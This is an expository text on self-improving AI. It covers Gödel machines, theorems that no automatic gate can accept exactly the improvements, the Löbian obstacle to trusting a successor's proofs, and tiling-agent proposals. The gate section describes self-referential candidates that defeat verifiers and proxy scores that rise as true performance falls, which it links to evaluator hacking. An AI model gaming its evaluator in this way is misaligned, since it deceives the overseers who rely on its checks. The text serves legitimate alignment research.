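The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the computer's memory. Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to actions. Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond, though they can leave it partly unknown, for instance by giving a set of probability distributions that includes the true one. Other axioms supply ordinary mathematics and probability theory. A utility axiom defines the goal, which is typically the expected sum of all rewards *r* from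 the present time *t* until the machine's life ends at time *T*:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here *s* is the state of the machine and *Env* the state of its environment. The last group of axioms describes what the memory contained at the start, including the solver, the searcher and the axioms themselves. The axioms can describe themselves without circularity because a program can print its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem shows.

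The searcher tries many small programs that construct proofs. These programs can add an axiom to a proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or copy part of the machine's current memory into the proof as an observed fact. Checking a proof is trivial because every line must come from one of these steps.

The machine can't easily observe its own memory, because reading the memory can change it. The program that reads the memory tracks its position with a pointer, which is stored in the same memory and changes as the program reads. Schmidhuber's copying instruction therefore first checks whether the value to be copied would change during the reading, and does nothing if it would.

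### The target theorem

Each candidate rewrite is itself a program. Before running it, the machine must prove a target theorem of this form:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep running the present program at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ comes too soon, the machine does not switch. Otherwise it waits until t₁ and runs the rewrite, which can overwrite all of its software.

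The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose the delivery planner has 100 days left and earns 800 points a day. Today the searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 820 points a day, but only by deleting the searcher to free its computing time. Suppose also that the axioms imply that the searcher, if left running, would find a rewrite worth 900 points a day after ten days. The totals are:

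Switch now: 100 × 820 = 82,000

Keep searching: 10 × 800 + 90 × 900 = 89,000

A rule that compared only 820 with 800 would switch and lose 7,000 points. The Gödel machine would not switch, because the target theorem is false. If the rewrite kept the searcher and did not slow it down, switching now would be worth 10 × 820 + 90 × 900 = 89,200 points, and the machine could switch without giving up the later gain.

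Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, then it has proved that switching now is worth more than waiting. Waiting includes every rewrite that the present searcher might find later, so Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The comparison covers only those rewrites, so a change can be globally optimal in this sense even if there is a much better planner that the searcher would never discover.

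The proof must also account for later rewrites. If a rewrite installed a searcher that accepted bad changes, those changes would lower the rewrite's expected utility. Schmidhuber argues that one target theorem therefore covers changes of every order, so no level needs its own monitor. Löb's theorem complicates the further question of whether a machine can prove that its successor's proofs are reliable.

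The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. For example, if a rewrite makes part of the searcher twice as fast, a short proof might show that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the time the change takes. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than complete ones. He also allows a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, which lets the machine make any change it can prove harmless.

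### What a proof cannot supply

A system that reasons correctly from false axioms can prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. Suppose one axiom states that a certain bridge is always open. The planner might prove that sending every van over the bridge is best, then strand them all when the bridge closes. This can happen even if the axioms are consistent, because a false axiom need not contradict the others.

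The closure could also make the axioms inconsistent. If the planner recorded it as an observed fact, that fact would contradict the axiom that the bridge is always open. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so the planner could then prove that any rewrite was beneficial. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these conflicts. For example, an axiom that the bridge is open with probability 0.99 does not contradict a closure. But if the true probability is 0.6, the planner will still make bad choices.

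Even if the axioms are true, the theorem guarantees only that a rewrite has higher expected utility. The rewrite can still turn out badly, so performance can fall from one version to the next.

Proving that a change is beneficial before making it does not ensure that the machine remains viable. Schmidhuber describes an environment that rewards the machine for repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which is the right choice if its axioms are true. If the environment later stops rewarding that action, the machine will have no way to find another strategy.

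The designers must also choose the utility function. A Gödel machine can replace this function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one, so it would keep a mistaken goal for the same reason a realistic agent would.

The searcher may also take far too long to find a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-building programs, giving shorter programs more. It finds a proof as fast as the best such program would, to within a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. With 16 possible instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets 1 in 16³⁰ of the time, or about 1 in 10³⁶. At a billion steps a second, a search of 10³⁶ steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. A machine could reduce this factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find the first proof with the original one.

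In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the main practical difficulty is obtaining an adequate model and proof for changes to complex learning systems, and they replace the proof with statistical evidence. Schmidhuber answers such worries by saying that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. This underrates testing, since engineers adopt many changes they cannot prove beneficial, and some of them work.

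### Attempts to build one

In 2011 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported building a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to run a Gödel machine. They also described a family of possible designs that search for proofs in different ways. They wrote a chapter about this work for Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

Steunebrink described the system, Sleight, in Muehlhauser's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). A program running on Sleight can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing. Sleight uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states to get the same effect as 3-Lisp's tower. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow".

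He also wanted the program to choose when to inspect itself. A machine that could change anything in its memory at two o'clock every morning, much like the planner's nightly tuner, would still be unable to choose when to make those changes. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself. The program can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight therefore has a fixed part, whereas the machine in Schmidhuber's theoretical design can modify all of its software.

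Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any time a solved technical problem, but the work on proofs was unfinished. In October 2013 he was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program running on it could reason about. Existing theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change, but here the prover would be part of the running code. Steunebrink did not know how well existing provers would work in this setting, and he described the full Gödel machine as ongoing work.

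He said he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, whose designers rely on experiment. He expected that stable growth might require people to spend a lot of time testing and correcting a system, much as they do with children.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

The Gödel machine's gate accepts a rewrite only with a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate of any kind can accept every improvement and nothing else for all programs.

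A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it never rejects an improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. The theorem is about gates that are both sound and complete and always reach a decision.

Moser and colleagues use a simple measure of quality. Let J(p) be 1 if program p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise, including when p runs forever, J(p) is 0. Program q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). Let V(p, q) be 1 if the gate accepts replacing p with q, and 0 if it rejects the replacement.

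Suppose, for contradiction, that V is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any program e, let f(e) be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with e, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. A computer can write f(e) by inserting the code of e into a template.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program q behaves exactly like f(q). So q runs the gate on itself:

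- If V(p, q) = 1, then q outputs 0.
- If V(p, q) = 0, then q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q does not improve on p and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so q improves on p and the gate is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject q, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

The gate cannot avoid this problem by running q, because q runs the gate, which would then run q again, and neither would finish. A gate that always finishes must stop the run at some point and give a verdict without the result.

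The same argument works for almost any measure of quality. The measure must depend only on what a program computes, and at least one achievable behaviour must be better than another. For the planner, q could contain a good routing strategy, a bad one and a copy of the gate. It would run the gate on itself, then use the good strategy if the gate rejected q and the bad one if the gate accepted q.

Much of this follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For a fixed p, being an improvement on p is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that their methods are classical. But their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats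 a given gate, and they extend the construction to a task that looks easier.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

A designer might settle for finding one improvement instead of judging every proposal. Moser and colleagues study a version of this problem in which a searcher receives the program that generates the proposals and must either return one proposal or report that it found no improvement. The searcher is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it always returns a proposal when at least one of them is an improvement.

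No searcher that always finishes can, for every possible generator, return only improvements and also find one whenever one exists. Moser and colleagues construct a generator that first proposes a program q and then proposes only copies of the present program p, which scores 0. The program q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it does not. If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If it reports finding nothing, it has missed q, which scores 1. If it returns a copy of p, that is not an improvement either.

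Letting the gate make random choices does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program could run this gate on every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight sequences, the probability is 0.75. If the program accepted whenever the probability was at least 1/2, it would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which the theorem rules out.

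Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy may also weaken if the system that writes the proposals can learn from past verdicts. A gate with memory has the same problem, because for each state it can be in, some candidate gets the wrong verdict.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not model a person as a program that always finishes with a verdict. They think this leaves room for checks from outside the loop. But this limit on the theorems is not evidence that people can judge every change correctly.

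### Limits on time and proposals

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by changing what the gate has to measure. Let J_T(p) be 1 if program p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can calculate this score by running p for at most T steps. If the searcher also considers at most B proposals and limits the number of steps the generator can take to write each one, it can test every proposal that arrives in time and return the first that scores higher than the current program.

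This searcher always finishes, and any program it returns raises the bounded score. If the generator writes all B proposals in time and at least one of them is an improvement, the searcher finds one. With 100 proposals, ten million steps to write each one and a million steps to test it, the whole search takes at most about 1.1 billion simulated steps.

The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem. To act on the searcher's result, it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps. The test would stop the candidate before it produced an output, so its bounded score would be 0 and the searcher would correctly pass over it.

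The limits can differ between proposals. The searcher could set a longer limit for a more complicated program, as long as it can calculate it in advance.

A planner that interacts with the world needs further restrictions. Moser and colleagues assume a fixed number of rounds, finitely many actions and observations, a time limit on each decision, and probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate as exact fractions. The gate can then work through every possible history and calculate the expected score exactly. If the rewards could be arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate might never be able to determine whether two scores were equal. It could still work by accepting only changes whose advantage exceeded a chosen margin, but it would miss smaller improvements.

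### Better test scores from worse programs

The recovered guarantees apply to the bounded score, which is a proxy for the quality the designers want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the proxy rises with each update while the true score falls.

Suppose the planner has to plan routes for six districts. In use, it has all night, but the gate allows only ten seconds per district. The original version, p₀, plans every district correctly but takes a minute for each. Each update makes the planner fast on one more district but makes it stop planning routes for another.

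| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Abandoned | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score must accept all three updates. In general, with 2k tasks, a series of k updates can raise the gate's score from 0 to k while reducing the number of tasks actually solved from 2k to k. None of the programs refers to itself or contains code meant to deceive the gate.

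The example does not depend on the starting score of 0, which would make an engineer suspicious. Suppose there are another 94 districts, which every version plans quickly and correctly. The gate's score then rises from 94 to 97 while the true score falls from 100 to 97. The two scores are equal at the end, so an engineer who checked the gate's accuracy on p₃ alone would find no error.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. The engineer must then test an old version as well, because the loss shows only in the comparison. With two minutes per district, p₃ would score the same as before, since it has no slow successes left, but p₀ would score 100. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

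The construction shows that such a series can exist, but not how often one would arise. Such a series would be more likely if the program that proposes updates had learned that speed raises the score.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every gate misjudges at least one candidate, but it doesn't show how common such candidates are. A gate could still be right about every proposal a firm ever receives. Most ordinary proposals, such as giving more weight to promised delivery times, don't contain a copy of the gate or depend on its verdict.

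Moser and colleagues regard the self-referential candidate as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing the intended work. They warn that the danger grows as systems learn to predict their reviewers. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a program trained to win acceptance has no reason to behave well only when rejected. EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic exploited a weakness in how credit was recorded, without needing to predict a verdict. Designers are more likely to meet something like the series of updates that trades slow successes for fast ones, since it requires only a proxy that leaves something out.

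Restricting the possible changes can remove the limit the theorem imposes. If the tuner could alter only five weights, each with ten settings, there would be 100,000 possible strategies, and the gate could replay last month's orders under every one to find which performed best. Letting the tuner write arbitrary code gives it more room for improvement, but also lets it write programs that the gate cannot evaluate.

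Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that must handle infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This answers the objection in principle, but a limited number of cases can still be too many to check. If the planner could receive any of 1,000 sets of orders each day, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of orders in a 30-day month. No gate could check them one by one, so it would need either a proof that covered them all or a test on a small sample.

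### What the Gödel machine gives up

The Gödel machine is sound relative to its axioms but not complete. When it finds no proof, its current program keeps running. Missing an improvement wastes the search time and forgoes whatever the rewrite would have gained, but it does not damage the program.

For the simple score J, any gate based on proofs from fixed, true axioms must miss some improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. If every such improvement had a proof, a computer could run p while searching all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually, either p would output 1 or the computer would find a proof that it never does. The computer could then decide, for every program, whether it outputs 1, which Rice's theorem rules out. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because a designer could repair a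 finite number of omissions by adding them to a list.

For example, p could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and output 1 only if it finds one. The conjecture, which is still unproven, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, q improves on p, but the gate cannot accept q until someone or something proves the conjecture. If the conjecture is true but does not follow from the axioms, the gate will never accept q.

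Schmidhuber's relaxed rule would solve this case. Since q already has the highest possible score, the machine can easily prove that q is at least as good as p. But it might spend its time on changes that bring no benefit, and it would still miss any rewrite it could not prove harmless.

Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. That ceiling applies only to changes that a machine can justify in advance from its axioms. A system that adopted an unproved rewrite could end up with a better program, or with one that no longer worked.

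## Why a system cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

A Gödel machine can replace its own proof searcher, and the new searcher may approve rewrites that the old one never evaluated. To justify the replacement, the machine needs grounds for accepting whatever the new searcher will prove. It can't check those proofs beforehand, because the point of a better searcher is to find proofs the old one would have missed.

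### Approving a successor without predicting it

Any system that builds a smarter one faces this difficulty. If it could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New report*, 2015). Fallenstein and Soares, whose paper the institute was announcing, call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

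People also trust systems whose exact actions they cannot predict. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have listed its moves in advance, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would choose moves that led towards a win.

Building a bad successor is more serious than a bad chess move by Deep Blue, because the successor may be impossible to remove. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the builder has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. Some researchers therefore want the builder to have a proof.

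Suppose the delivery planner may act only when it has proved from its axioms that the act is safe, meaning that no driver will exceed the legal working hours. It wants to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The successor will choose among millions of routes that the planner has never examined, so the planner needs a general principle:

If my successor proves that an act is safe, the act is safe.

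The planner has to prove the principle before it can rely on it, and two theorems of mathematical logic are obstacles to such a proof. The principle nonetheless looks harmless, because the planner already acts on its own proofs and the successor's proofs will use the same axioms.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. The theorems apply if a computer can list the axioms and they include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Gödel showed how to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also express facts about its own proofs.

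T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P. The statement □P, also in the language of T, means "there is a proof of P in T". A proof of □P shows that a proof of P exists, which is different from having that proof. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and sound if everything it proves is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

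If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. T can also prove this fact about itself, which logicians write as □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means "T proves P".

The proof uses three conditions on provability:

1. If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. When T proves something, it can also prove that it does.
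2. T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). T can prove that its proofs combine in the usual way.
3. T ⊢ □P → □□P. T can prove the first condition about itself.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's encoding supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P":

T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P)

Now suppose that T ⊢ □P → P. T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L
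2. □(L → (□L → P)), by the first condition
3. □L → □(□L → P), by the second condition
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by the second condition again
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to
9. □L, by the first condition
10. P, from lines 7 and 9

Gödel's theorem follows by taking P to be ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that T does not prove a contradiction, so if T could prove this statement, T would also prove ⊥.

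Demski and Garrabrant show how Löb's theorem can lead a program to take a $5 note when it could have taken and kept a $10 note instead. The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof, within a set time, that doing so pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can prove each of these steps, so it can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

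### The obstacle

Let P be the statement that a particular act is safe. The planner needs to prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every act the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for acts it can already prove safe, and for those it does not need the successor's proofs.

Restricting the principle to statements about safety, the only ones for which the planner needs it, does not help. If T proved □P → P for every statement P that an act is safe, then by Löb's theorem, T would also prove that every act is safe, including sending a driver out for thirty hours without a break. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty for agents that build other agents and named it the Löbian obstacle.

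*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts a case from earlier work, in which a machine may act once it has verified a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine then knows only that a proof exists, so it must fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. The same problem can arise in the machine's own reasoning. It might prove in a page that a proof exists when the proof itself is too long for any computer to write out.

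An engineer could fix both cases by changing the rule so that a proof of □P permits whatever a proof of P permits. Weaver shows that this is not enough. The machine may prove that, for every number n, the statement A(n) has a proof, and still be unable to prove that A(n) is true for every n. For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that every A(n) has a proof, because if n encodes no proof of 0 = 1, a finite check will establish that, and if n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But proving that A(n) is true for every n would mean proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

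The planner is in the same position. It can prove that for every act the successor takes, there is a proof that the act is safe. But the amended rule doesn't let it conclude from this that every act the successor takes is safe.

The same obstacle arises outside arithmetic. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies the proof to the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use for knowledge and belief, where □ means "the agent knows". The most common logic of knowledge satisfies the same three conditions and has □P → P as an axiom, because nobody can know something false. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement. Banning such sentences would avoid this, but Ahrenbach weakens the axioms instead, arguing that people reason about such sentences without difficulty and that a logic without them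 would no longer describe people.

### A chain of three

A theory cannot prove its own soundness, but it can prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the planner's original axioms, T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ be T₁ plus the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because each new principle concerns the proofs of the previous theory.

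| Planner | Acts on proofs in | Can trust every proof in |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| B | T₁ | T₀ |
| C | T₀ | only theories weaker than T₀ |

Planner A uses T₂ and builds B, knowing that B will act only on proofs in T₁. Because T₂ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true, A can prove that all of B's acts will be safe without predicting any of them. B may then build C, and can justify this in the same way because T₁ includes the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. C can still plan safe routes, but it cannot prove that a successor that also uses T₀ will always act safely. It has to weaken the axioms further or stop building successors.

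Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that every chain of this kind must lose strength at each step. A designer who starts at T₁₀₀ gets a hundred successors before the chain reaches T₀. Starting from an infinite level does not remove the limit. A planner could use a theory that includes the soundness of Tₙ for every whole number n, but its successor would have to use one particular Tₙ. If n is a billion, a billion more successors can follow. Logicians can define higher infinite levels, but any sequence that descends through them ends after finitely many steps.

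This decline might never matter to a real delivery firm. With one rewrite a night, a billion levels would last about 2.7 million years, and the firm could easily choose a larger starting number. A weaker theory reduces what a planner could prove given unlimited time, but it does not make the planner slower or worse at finding routes. B might search a million times faster than A.

More seriously, A cannot approve an exact copy of itself. A design tiles if an agent of that design approves of building another agent of the same design, and so on without end. These planners do not tile, although C's axioms are as reliable as they were when A and B used them. The problem also arises without a new program because, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* notes, it applies to any agent of this kind that reasons about its own future behaviour. If A leaves its code alone, tomorrow's A will still use T₂, and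 today's A cannot prove that everything it will prove tomorrow is true.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next sound. With these theories, every agent in an endless chain could trust its successor's proofs. But Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that the theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements.

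The procrastination paradox shows how this can happen. Suppose the firm asks the planner to send one van for repainting, on any day it likes. A new version of the planner takes over every night, for ever. Sending the van is a nuisance, so each version puts it off if it can prove that a later version will send it. Today's version reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's version will either send the van or prove that a later version will.
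2. If tomorrow's version proves this, it is true, because its proofs are reliable.
3. Either way, the van will go on some day after today.
4. Today's version can therefore put it off.

Every version reasons the same way, so the van never goes. The conclusion in step 3 is false, but nothing that happens on any given day disproves it, because the van could always still go on a later day.

The reasoning is circular because each version relies on the next, and none has a reason of its own to send the van. A deadline would provide one. If the van had to go by day 30, the version running that day would have no successor to leave it to and would send the van, so the earlier versions would have been right to wait. The declining chain also gets the van painted, because planner C has to send the van itself when it cannot prove that a successor would.

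Letting a system trust its successors without limit risks endless delay, but preventing that delay may remove the trust. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) modelled an agent whose future versions, like the agent itself, are ordinary parts of the environment. They found that naive approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or leave it unable to approve its successors. Later proposals avoid both failures, but *Vingean Reflection*, a post about a MIRI workshop, calls them "by no means satisfactory".

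### Does the obstacle matter for systems that do not use proofs?

Hardly any working system waits for a proof before it acts, and people plan for next year without proving that they will still reason well by then. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A planner that requires only a 99.9 per cent chance that its successor's acts are safe does not need to prove □P → P, so Löb's theorem does not stop it.

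This is a good reason not to treat the obstacle as a limit on what machines can do. But it doesn't explain when a probabilistic agent should trust its successor, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive result of that kind. The usual reply to the objection is that the obstacle exposes a gap in the theory. People seem justified in trusting their later selves, at least some of the time, yet formal proof, the best-understood model of sound reasoning, cannot express why. Fallenstein and Soares defend studying simple, idealised models for this reason. If nobody can say why trust is justified when every assumption is explicit, it will be hard to tell when that justification fails in a neural network.

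A second reply is that risk accumulates over many rewrites. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through a million rewrites without a disaster, the risk from each has to be about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing can't establish a risk that low, but a proof might.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) questions how much a proof can establish, because an agent's proofs about the world depend on the probabilities it assumed at the start and on its memory being reliable. If a memory chip has a greater than one in a hundred million chance of corrupting a proof, the proof cannot bring the risk of error below that level. Hibbard also argues that logical reasoning is so much less efficient than statistical learning that an agent relying on it could not behave intelligently. These are strong objections to building a planner that acts only on proofs, but weaker objections to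 using proofs to study trust, which does not require building such a planner.

Hibbard's most direct criticism is that the obstacle depends on infinity. Peano arithmetic describes infinitely many numbers, but he estimates that the universe has no more than 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. In a theory about a fixed, finite set of things, "every district has a van" is short for "district 1 has a van, and district 2 has a van", and so on. A computer can settle any such statement by checking each case, so the theory is consistent and complete. Hibbard could find no counterpart to Gödel's theorems for theories of this sort, and concludes that agents could avoid the obstacle by using such theories.

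The list has 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ cases, too many for any computer to work through, and Hibbard accepts that an agent would have to use equations and procedures as shorthand. He regards checking these as ordinary software verification. A finite theory removes Löb's theorem as a barrier, but a planner that builds a cleverer successor still can't check all the successor's proofs one at a time. It needs a general reason to accept them, which a finite theory doesn't supply.

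Designers may be able to avoid the question by leaving part of the system fixed. A reader's comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, suggests assuming that the learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level" and that everything below it becomes very powerful. People would then judge the fixed part once, and no successor would need to justify replacing it. But the system could not repair mistakes in that part, as with AERA's protected code.

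## Formal ways to trust a successor

Researchers have also looked for a weaker kind of trust that would leave every part of the system replaceable, instead of keeping some part fixed. It must require less than □P → P, which Löb's theorem rules out, and still let a planner approve a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

### An unspecified number of safe days

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's method, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same axioms from one version to the next and weakens the goal instead. Let U be Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. U also has a new principle:

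If κ > 0 and U proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)

A proof about κ days therefore guarantees only κ − 1 of them. The delivery planner may act when U proves that nothing will go wrong for κ days, including the day it acts.

Suppose the planner wants a faster successor with the same theory and rule to take over tomorrow. Whatever the successor does tomorrow, there will be a proof in U that nothing goes wrong for κ days from then. If κ is above 0, the new principle turns this into a guarantee of κ − 1 days. The planner can check that nothing goes wrong today, which makes κ days in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The planner has therefore met its rule without predicting any routes, and the successor can approve its own successor in the same way, so the design tiles.

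U's theorems are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new principle is trivially true, so the theorems are as safe as those of ordinary arithmetic. When κ is 1, the principle requires only that the theorems hold at 0, which they do, and the same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number. Löb's theorem doesn't make U inconsistent either. If U could prove that κ is above 0, the principle would amount to □P → P for any statement P that doesn't mention κ. U can't prove this about κ, because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0.

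The planner cannot prove that κ is not 0, and if κ is 0, its guarantee is empty. An engineer who accepts the argument about U's theorems can conclude that an act with such a proof is safe for any number of days, but the planner cannot draw that conclusion without running into Löb's theorem again.

The method also suits some goals better than others. Suppose the firm wants a van repainted within κ + 1 days. The planner has to prove that its plan works even if κ is 0, in which case the van must be sent for repainting today, so the planner can never leave the job to a successor. This prevents the endless delay of the procrastination paradox, but it also rules out a sensible delay of one day.

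*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gets a similar result without a new symbol. A program X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. If X can't lose in one step, then neither can Y, as long as Peano arithmetic is sound. Since X turns into Y after one step, X can't lose in two steps, and so neither can Y. Repeating the argument shows that X never loses. Only someone making this argument from outside has to assume that Peano arithmetic is sound, so X doesn't have to prove it.

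### Trusting a successor to be consistent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an infinite sequence of theories in which each proved the next sound, but the sequence turned out to be unsound. Fallenstein found that a sequence of sound theories is possible if each has to prove only that the next is consistent.

One such sequence uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For each whole number n, let Sₙ be Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

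If n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent

A computer can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so every Sₙ can complete the check and conclude that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. Without the condition about ZFC, Peano arithmetic could show in a single proof that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, and by Löb's theorem all of them would be inconsistent. With the condition, a proof about the whole sequence would need the consistency of ZFC, which none of these theories can prove.

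If a consistent theory proves that no driver will ever exceed the legal hours, then none will, provided that the theory can compute what happens each day. If a driver did exceed them, the theory could compute events up to that day and prove the violation, which would contradict its own proof. But a consistent theory can falsely prove that something will happen some day, so a planner that relies on the sequence can trust its successors to avoid accidents but not to get a van repainted.

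Each theory in the sequence is weaker than the one before, but all of them contain Peano arithmetic, so the chain can continue forever. Weaver considers Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own constructions of unending chains clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thinks the nonstandard flavour is probably unavoidable unless somebody states the problem differently.

### A second agent that may think but not act

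Weaver's own proposal replaces truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. His axioms include a rule he calls capture:

P → Assertible(P)

They leave out the converse, which he calls release:

Assertible(P) → P

Release is less harmless than it looks, because accepting it means accepting every justification as valid, including any that used release. Weaver also gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

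A sentence about itself shows why he leaves these out. Let L be "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but capture makes it assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false. With release, if L were assertible, it would be true, but L is false, so L is not assertible. That is L itself, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops at the falsity of L, without making L both true and false.

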